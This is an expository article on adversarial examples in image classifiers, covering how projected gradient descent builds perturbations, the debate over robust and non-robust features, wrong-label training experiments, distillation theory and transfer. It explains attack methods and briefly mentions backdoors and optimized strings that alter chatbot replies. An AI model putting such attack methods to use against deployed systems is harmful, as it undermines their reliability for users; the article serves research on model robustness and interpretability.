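# Adversarial inputs as probes of the features that models rely on

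## What adversarial inputs are and what they could show about a model

An adversarial input is an image or a text that an algorithm has optimized to change what a machine-learning model does. In the best-known kind, the algorithm starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see. The model then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a network that had recognized the panda then labelled it a gibbon.

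Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect about a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found it in every network they studied and called the altered images adversarial examples. The size of the changes alone could not explain the errors. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as strong, in directions found by optimization, reduced accuracy to zero.

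An "adversarial example" usually means an input changed slightly so that a model errs, even though the correct answer is still the same. "Optimized input" is a broader term for any image or text that an algorithm has searched for to produce a chosen output or internal activation. Examples include images made by starting from noise and adjusting it to activate a single unit of a network, and unreadable strings that alter a chatbot's reply.

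Security researchers treat adversarial inputs as a threat. Other researchers use them to probe what a model responds to, because an optimizer can find patterns that a person wouldn't think to try. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns should be called features of the model. More than a decade after adversarial inputs were discovered, Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the field still had no widely accepted explanation for them.

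### How an algorithm builds an adversarial example

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small labelled photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into a label. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called the network's activations. One layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation, so researchers speak of "directions" in a model's activations. The final layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

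Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

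Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, moving every pixel up or down by the full permitted amount according to the sign of its slope. Projected gradient descent, the method behind most of the image studies discussed here, takes many smaller steps:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y its correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. This range is the perturbation budget, ε.

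For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on CIFAR-10, where colour values run from 0 to 255. A colour value of 120 in the original photograph can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. The algorithm first moves it to a random point in that range, say 125. If the slope of the loss is positive there, the value goes to 127. If the slope is still positive, the next step would give 129, so the projection sets the value back to 128. Each step moves all 3,072 values at once, and the algorithm then recomputes the gradient because the slopes have changed. The paper used seven rounds for training and twenty for the hardest test. In a "targeted" attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and uses the same procedure to lower the loss for that label.

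An adversarial perturbation is one of many changes to an image that work about equally well, which matters when using it to draw conclusions about a model. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but the resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region and roughly at right angles to one another.

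The budget also needs a measure of size, usually either the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm, as above) or the straight-line length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use the standard formal definition, in which any image within the budget counts if the classifier's label changes. The budget is supposed to guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, but it can fail to. Mądry and colleagues point out that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and the model's answer to that square should not be called an error.

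A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, so the search can't change text in arbitrarily small steps. Instead, it swaps whole tokens, often using the gradient as a rough guide to which swaps to try, and keeps those that bring the model's output closer to the chosen one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums them. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the sum by ε·m·n. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise does not accumulate like this, because its increases and decreases cancel. In a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack that changed each pixel by up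 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation consisted only of the signs of the model's weights, and a person looking at it would not have guessed that it had to do with 3s and 7s.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of deep networks, because it assumes that a network behaves like a linear model near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that original and attacked images lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the output. How a network comes to have weights that allow this is a separate question.

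### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

One proposal is that the weights come from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise for tasks with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. It defines a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature in this sense is a pattern in the data and need not correspond to any direction in a network's activations.

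A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over ordinary data. With balanced classes this quantity is simply the correlation between feature and label. A feature is *γ-robustly useful* if it keeps an average of at least γ when an attacker changes each input in the worst way the budget allows:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. It predicts the label in ordinary data, but a small perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

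An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how a pattern can predict the label very well and still be fragile. Each of 1,000 inputs is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1·y and standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. The two classes overlap almost completely on any one input, so its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 1,000 inputs keeps the mean at 0.1·y but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

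If an attacker shifts every input by 0.2 against the label, a fifth the size of the noise already in it, each mean moves from 0.1·y to −0.1·y. The accuracy of the average drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, and its correlation with y goes from about 0.95 to about −0.95. Shifts of the same size in random directions would have left the accuracy at 99.9%.

Tsipras and colleagues add one more input, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. This input is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign.

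| Feature | Correlation with y | Correlation under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak input | 0.10 | −0.10 | 54% | 46% |
| Average of 1,000 weak inputs | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong input | 0.90 | 0.70 | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the average, which is not a mistake by that standard. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the data distribution itself.

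The definitions have known faults that affect everything built on them. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that a mixture can satisfy them for the wrong reason. The example adds the strong input above to a sum of many pure-noise inputs, giving the two parts equal weight. The mixture correlates with the label because of the strong input, and an attacker can change it greatly because of the noise. By the definition, it is a useful, non-robust feature, though its useful part is robust and its fragile part carries no information about y. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because, for every robust feature, some other function agrees with it on all real data but differs just off the data, where an attacker can reach. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the definition. Engstrom, Ilyas and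 colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, conceded Goh's point about the theory but argued that their experiments, which trained new classifiers on relabelled adversarial images, rule out such mixtures even though the definitions do not.

### Adversarial training and transfer

Two further tools recur in nearly every study. Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each batch of images the procedure runs an attack against the network as it currently stands, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

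min over weights of E[ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

with the attack as the inner problem and the training as the outer one. Researchers call the result a robust model, always relative to some budget and norm. In the 1,000-input setting such training should push a classifier off the average and onto the strong input, and Tsipras and colleagues prove a result of this form for a standard type of linear classifier, which ends up with 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

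The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against large single-step perturbations became resistant to those but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their large CIFAR-10 network of 2017 labelled 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under their twenty-step attack, the adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% correctly. Gorton and Lewis still listed the loss of ordinary accuracy in 2025 among the phenomena that a theory of adversarial examples has to explain.

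A robust model is an imperfect control for an ordinary one. The two can share data and architecture, and the robust model supposedly has no non-robust features, but adversarial training changes other things too. For instance, it requires much more capacity. In the 2017 study, small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one class for every input. A difference between a robust and an ordinary model could come from that pressure on capacity rather than from the features they use.

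An adversarial input transfers when it was optimized to fool one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data. They had thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbation would be an accident of one training run. In the 1,000-input example, transfer is unavoidable because every accurate classifier relies on the same weak inputs, so the same shift fools them all. But transfer could also occur because networks trained in the same way make the same mistake. Transfer therefore shows that the cause is not specific to one network, but it doesn't show whether that cause is a pattern that helps on ordinary data.

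### What a successful attack establishes

Writers on this subject often run three claims together:

- The input changes the model's output.
- The pattern that the perturbation adds predicts the label in ordinary data.
- The model uses that pattern on ordinary inputs.

When an attack succeeds, only the claim about the output is certain. All three claims hold in the 1,000-input example, where the distribution and the classifier are known by construction, but neither is known that way for a network trained on photographs.

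It is easy to change a model's output without using any predictive pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart even when each pixel is changed by up to 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. He then trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image. The only pattern in this data that predicts the label is overall brightness, which a change of 0.01 barely alters.

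A perturbation may also contain a predictive pattern that did not contribute to the error. In Nakkiran's example, an attack changes a network's label for a picture from "dog" to "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the gradient may tint the picture blue while also adding a lot of what looks like static. If the static alone would have changed the label, the attack is not evidence that the network recognizes planes by the blue sky.

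Whether a model uses a pattern on ordinary inputs is the hardest of the three to establish. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish "sensitivity" from "reliance". A network can be sensitive to a pattern, meaning that adding the pattern changes the output, even if ordinary images never contain enough of it to matter. For example, some units stay inactive below a threshold, and an attack can push one past a threshold that no ordinary image reaches. Evidence of reliance has to come from other tests, such as removing the pattern from ordinary inputs, or suppressing the activations that carry it, and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

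### Three accounts of where adversarial examples come from

Ilyas and colleagues hold that adversarial examples exploit real features that people do not use. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict their labels, even on new images. Models learn these patterns because training reinforces any signal that improves prediction, and an attack reverses them. The perturbation would therefore provide information about both the data and the model. It should contain enough signal for a new network to learn something true from it, and it should transfer to other networks, since they will have learned the same patterns.

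The opposing account treats adversarial examples as bugs of one network. A network fitted to a finite and partly mislabelled sample acquires sensitivities that correspond to nothing in the world, as happened with Nakkiran's black and white squares. An adversarial bug works on one trained network without altering any pattern that predicts the label. It should fail on a separately trained network, and a new network trained on such examples should learn nothing from them. Studying the bug teaches a researcher about that one network's weights, which may be worthwhile, but it would be a mistake to look for a concept behind it.

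The third account is interference, and here "feature" means a direction in the model's activations. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition) must use overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 unrelated features each overlap a target by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's activation by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, though nothing in the image resembles the target. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why perturbations look like noise. The model may use each feature in the perturbation even though the combination has no meaning of its own, so an investigator who took the whole perturbation for the model's representation of a gibbon would be misreading it. This account is also consistent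 with transfer if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways.

These accounts are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues grant in a footnote that adversarial examples can have other causes. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Nakkiran concludes that both features and bugs exist and that which one turns up depends on the attack, since the standard attack finds features and an attack designed to avoid them finds many bugs.

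## Training new models on adversarial perturbations

A new network should be able to learn something true from adversarial perturbations if the features account is correct, but not if the bugs account is. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained new networks on each in the ordinary way, and measured accuracy on the original test photographs.

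Two of the four sets, called robust and non-robust, consist of images rebuilt from a network's activations. The other two consist of photographs perturbed towards a target class and labelled with that class. The target is chosen at random in the random-label set and determined from the true class by a rule in the fixed-label set.

### Images rebuilt from a network's activations

The last layer of a classifier receives only the activations of the penultimate layer, so whatever the classifier uses to choose a label must be present in those activations. Ilyas and colleagues treat them as the full list of the network's features.

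To build the robust set, they start with an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they pick an unrelated training image at random and change its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until its penultimate activations come close to those of x:

min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

Here g maps an image to its penultimate-layer activations, and the finished image x_r gets the label of x. The starting image is unrelated to x, so its contents have no link to that label on average. A pattern that the robust network ignores should therefore be useless for classification in the new set. This works only if the optimization leaves untargeted patterns unchanged, which the paper assumes.

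The non-robust set is made by the same procedure, but with an ordinarily trained network. Its images look mostly like the photographs they started from. A picture of a truck may be labeled "frog" because it produces activations in the network that match those for a frog.

The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, with attack budgets in the ℓ2 norm and pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Ordinary test images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
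|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust set withstands the weaker attack about half the time, although nothing in the training procedure defends against attacks. Engstrom and colleagues use this as a counterexample to any theory that one ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or an excess of parameters, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the altered images do not simply store the first network's weights.

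The robustness is modest, though, and it depends on the training procedure as well as the images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust set and tested a model trained on it with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent alone. Accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 18.9%. In a separate comparison, leaving out the usual random flips and crops during training cut this accuracy from 19.5% to 8.2%.

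More surprisingly, a network trained on the non-robust set labels 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, even though the set's labels look random to a person. When the optimization started from noise instead of a photograph, accuracy fell to 45.6%, perhaps because the resulting images were too different from the test photographs.

### Wrong labels that only the perturbation supports

The two wrong-label sets use a conventional attack. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues choose a target class t, run 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards t against an ordinary network, and store the perturbed photograph with t as its label. On CIFAR-10, they limit the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, changes each by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

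In the random-label set, t is equally likely to be any of the classes. In the fixed-label set it is always the next class in the list, so every aeroplane carries the label "automobile" and every automobile the label "bird". The paper reports these accuracies on the untouched test sets:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
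| Fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. The groups are very uneven, because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in them are dog breeds. If every original class supplies the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because its ten classes are equally large and random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

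The fixed-label set is the harder test because the visible content of each photograph predicts its training label perfectly. In the random-label set, visible content has no link to the label, so it neither helps nor misleads. In the fixed-label set, a network could learn what aeroplanes look like, label them automobiles, and get every training image right. Such a network would score 0% on the test set, below the 10% expected by chance. The actual score of 43.7% therefore means that the network learned from the perturbations even though a perfect visible cue was available.

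Two checks support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the fixed-label network by the shifted labels, counting "automobile" as the right answer for an aeroplane, its accuracy was 16.2%. They also rebuilt the training set with perturbations made against a robust network, which should contain few non-robust patterns. The result reversed, with accuracy of 5.8% by the true labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones. The original random-label and fixed-label networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected by other researchers, so the results do not depend on one much-used test set.

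These experiments test whether the patterns in a perturbation predict labels in ordinary data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that if the attack had exploited a pattern that the first network is sensitive to but that is unrelated to the class in real photographs, a new network would have learned to depend on that pattern and failed on the test set. It did not fail, so ordinary photographs must contain enough of the pattern for a network to classify by it.

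### Visible patterns that leak into the perturbation

A network trained on the random-label set could still learn from robust features, because a small perturbation can also shift them slightly towards the assigned labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the labels are coded in the same way, and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.1. Because the labels are random, the product of feature and label averages zero before the attack. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each image's assigned label, which raises the average to 0.1. A network could learn the robust feature from this weak correlation and then classify real cats and dogs correctly.

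Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters. He took the ten class scores of a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10. Because these scores are linear functions of the pixels, he could verify their robustness by calculation instead of relying on attacks. He then trained a new linear classifier on the wrong-label sets, using only the ten scores as input. It labelled 23.5% of the test photographs correctly after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-label set.

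Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network could extract robust features that a linear one cannot. A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests a leak. They used a robust network to make a random-label set, whose perturbations should contain robust patterns and little else, and training on it gave 25.2%.

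The 63.3% figure does not measure the effect of non-robust features alone. The 40-point difference between the two figures does not measure it either, because the two kinds of pattern can lead to the same correct answers.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and said it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-label set. In the cat-and-dog example, a fixed rule labels every cat "dog", so the average product starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. Robust features still point to the wrong class, and any leak makes them only slightly less misleading. Goh agreed that the fixed-label result is more convincing and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

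The fixed-label set also helps address Nakkiran's worry that predictive patterns may be only a by-product of the attack. Engstrom and colleagues answer that if the perturbations held only a faint trace of such patterns, training should have favoured the visible rule, which fits every image. The new network instead scored 43.7% by the true labels and 16.2% by the shifted ones. This shows that the patterns are plentiful in the perturbations, but not that they caused the first network's errors.

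### Learning the patterns or copying the network

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues instead that a new network trained on the wrong labels partly copies the trained network that produced them, because the labels carry information about that network. Researchers call this distillation.

He showed that a network can learn to classify images correctly from mislabelled ones even without perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set, and had it label the 50,000 training photographs. He then threw away every photograph it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 photographs, all unaltered and mislabelled, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In a more extreme case, he used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a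 dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures then recognized 91% of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. The new network learns the association and does fairly well on real frogs. It learns features from the first network, and it works on new photographs only if those features do. They also cite a dataset of non-transferable adversarial examples that Nakkiran built. Its labels match the first network's answers, but a new network trained on it learns nothing useful.

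Wallace's mislabelled photographs still contain visible cues that a model can learn from, such as the green background, so his result does not show that faint patterns are unimportant. In the fixed-label set, relying on the visible cues would lead a model to wrong predictions. But Wallace is right that learning from a network's errors is a general phenomenon, and that success at it does not by itself identify a special kind of feature.

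A short calculation shows how the copying can work. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and a linear classifier that scores an image by how far it lies along a direction u of length 1. To push image x_n towards target t_n, an attacker adds ε·t_n·u. Now build a second linear classifier in the simplest way, by multiplying each perturbed image by its new label and averaging:

(1/N) Σ t_n (x_n + ε t_n u) = (1/N) Σ t_n x_n + ε u

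The last term has no t_n because t_n² = 1, so every image adds the same amount along u, whatever its label. If the targets are random, the first term shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so with enough images the second classifier ends up close to the first.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a result of this form for networks with one hidden layer. In its setting, u is a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label. A single perturbation that looks like noise therefore contains information about the whole training set. With random targets and enough data, the second network makes the same predictions as the first, except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

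The proof requires the training images to be nearly orthogonal and the perturbation budget to shrink as the training set grows. In practice, budgets do not shrink this way. The proof also deals mainly with random labels. When a fixed rule flips the labels, the paper also assumes that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. That assumption is much of what the fixed-label experiment was meant to show, so the theory does not independently support it.

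*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, a second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), dropped the condition on the training images. Its theorem holds for any data distribution and for a standard single-step attack, provided that the network is wide enough for its weights to move very little during training. The two networks then agree on an input if it lies far enough from the decision boundaries of two simple functions that approximate the networks, and if those functions give it the same sign. More input dimensions always make this easier, while a larger perturbation budget, more images and longer training help only up to a point. The paper's main stated limits are that it covers only two-layer networks and features no more complex than the training images, whereas attacks on deep networks presumably exploit features that arise in later layers.

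Because the theorem holds for any distribution, it also covers data in which no pattern could predict the label of a new input. Kumano and colleagues tested such a case in the earlier paper. They drew 10,000-dimensional inputs at random, gave them random labels and trained a network to memorize them. They then attacked that network, adding the perturbations to 10,000 fresh samples of noise. A new network trained only on the perturbed noise labelled the memorized inputs with 99% accuracy. When trained without the perturbations, it did no better than guessing.

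A successful copy therefore shows only that the perturbations contain what the first network learned, which may be predictive patterns or memorized accidents of its training data. The evidence for predictive patterns is the second network's accuracy on photographs that neither network had trained on. Ilyas and colleagues' result still holds because they measured this accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 results have held up in replication. Kumano and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with a different architecture and obtained 77.1% accuracy with random wrong labels and 42.8% with fixed ones. When the attacks changed only a few pixels of each photograph, accuracy was still 54.9% with random labels but only 16.8% with fixed ones.

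The same experiments show a large gap between the theory and the behaviour of deep networks on photographs. According to the one-layer analysis, perturbations should be easier to learn from when they are added to pure noise, because noise has no misleading content. Networks trained this way reached 28% to 33% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives an earlier example of the same gap. It proves that a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on a simple artificial task after a strong attacker has effectively mislabelled almost all of its training data, but notes that this does not happen on CIFAR-10.

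### The same patterns under other training methods

All of these experiments train classifiers using labels throughout training. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is too narrow a test. They draw a comparison with a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training images of one class. A classifier will learn to use the mark, but nobody would call it a real feature of the class. They propose that a real feature should be useful to many kinds of learning.

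They therefore trained networks in four ways on robust and non-robust sets. One was ordinary classification. The other three use no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image.

To score a network trained without labels, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its activations, using the labels of the altered set. They calculated relative usefulness by dividing its accuracy on the ordinary test images by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on the original photographs. A value of 1 means the altered set is as good as the original photographs. A set's overall score is its worst result across the four methods.

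On CIFAR-10, this worst-case score was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust Tiny-ImageNet images were still quite useful for ordinary classification, with a relative usefulness of 0.645. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

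The gap is large, but the comparison is uneven. In their construction, the optimizer could change images in the robust set without limit, so these images come to look like their labelled class. It had to keep each image in the non-robust set within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of an unrelated photograph. For a method that trains without labels, the non-robust set is therefore a collection of ordinary photographs with very faint perturbations. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the squared size of the perturbation is roughly a thousandth of the variation in a typical image. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains almost nothing by representing it. The linear classifier then has to predict labels unrelated to the visible content of the images, using activations that mostly describe that content.

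A low score in this test is therefore to be expected even if the faint patterns predict labels well. It shows that these training methods do not learn the patterns unless doing so helps predict the training labels. The comparison did not include the fixed-label and random-label sets, which provide the more direct evidence for non-robust features.

The patterns that the fixed-label network learned also differ from backdoors in that they help it classify untouched photographs. A backdoor relies on a planted mark, which predicts the label only in images that someone has tampered with and is absent from an untouched test set.

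Li and colleagues also made non-robust sets with networks that had trained without labels. A new network trained on the set from a contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it also used contrastive learning, but 18.7% when it used ordinary classification. Sets made with masked-image and diffusion networks gave 22.2% and 31.1% under their own methods and less under the others. Contrastive learning thus also finds imperceptible patterns, and they differ from those that classification finds.

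Usefulness across methods is a reasonable test, in principle, of whether a feature is "real" if that means something about frogs that any good description of the image should include. Non-robust features do badly on this test, even allowing for the uneven comparison. But the test is irrelevant to finding out what a particular classifier uses. A classifier can depend heavily on a pattern that no diffusion model would ever represent, and explaining its decisions requires knowing about that pattern.

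### What follows for explaining models

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be expected to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They said that making explanations look more natural, by building in assumptions about what people find meaningful, would hide patterns that the model uses. They proposed changing training so that models rely on features that people also use.

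The argument holds only if models rely on non-robust features when they classify ordinary images. The fixed-label experiment makes this likely, since the patterns occur in ordinary photographs, predict the class, and change the first network's answer when an attacker adds them. It does not show how much of the network's accuracy on ordinary images comes from them. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the training set measures how much more models rely on non-robust features than on robust ones. But the attack ran until the first network assigned the image firmly to the target class, so the training images may contain these patterns at a strength that no natural photograph has. A new network's reliance on exaggerated patterns is poor evidence of how much a network trained on real images relies on each kind of feature. If robust features account for most decisions, an explanation in terms of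 visible parts would be incomplete but still largely faithful.

The argument also depends on non-robust features being meaningless to people, but a feature counts as non-robust because it is fragile, whether or not a person could understand it. The average of 1,000 weak inputs that Tsipras and colleagues used is non-robust, yet "the average of all the inputs" is a complete explanation that anyone can follow. A person could not spot the pattern by looking at a list of the 1,000 numbers, but could compute the average and check that the model uses it.

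An explanation that only highlights visible parts of an image, such as a cat's ears, will be incomplete if the model also uses patterns too faint to see. Smoothing the explanation until it looks sensible makes the omission harder to notice. But the wrong-label experiments do not rule out a faithful explanation in another form, such as a measured statistic of the image or a description of what a direction in the activations responds to. The experiments show that the perturbations contain predictive patterns but do not identify any, so it remains open whether people could understand those patterns once isolated.

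## Whether other models are fooled by the same perturbations

The wrong-label experiments measure what a new network learns from tens of thousands of perturbed photographs at once, so they don't show whether any one adversarial example contains a predictive pattern or exploits a quirk in the attacked network's weights. A single image can be tested by checking whether it transfers, meaning that it also fools separately trained networks. It should transfer if the perturbation reverses a pattern in the data, but not if it exploits a quirk that came from the attacked network's random starting weights and the order of its training images.

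In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) built a perturbation from data alone. They computed the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average handwritten 7, and moved each test image a fixed distance along it towards the other digit. The correct answer stayed obvious, though some images showed a faint ghost of a digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network without convolutions, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. A pattern in the data can therefore fool quite different models, but when a perturbation fools different models, it is less certain that a pattern in the data is the reason.

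### Architectures that learn more from the perturbations

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, the architectures that learn most from a network's perturbations should also be the easiest to fool with its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 with five architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-label set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network), and measured its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it.

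The ResNet-50's attacks fooled an architecture more often if it had higher accuracy after fixed-label training. The same relation held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the label the attacker wanted.

Five architectures are a small sample, and the result has another possible explanation. An architecture similar to a ResNet-50 might learn the same predictive patterns and, separately, develop the same flaws. Accuracy on ordinary photographs shows that the perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not that those patterns cause the transfer. A more direct test keeps the architecture fixed and changes the perturbations.

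### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran ran such a test in 2019. He trained one CIFAR-10 network f to attack and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of f for a target class t. His attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where y is the correct label. The added term penalizes any change that makes the other ten networks less sure of the correct answer. The search should therefore avoid patterns that all the networks use and keep only what works on f.

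He then tried the results on newly trained networks that were not used in the attack. He also repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The last two columns show how accurately a new network trained on the perturbed images with shifted labels classifies ordinary test photographs.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
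|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

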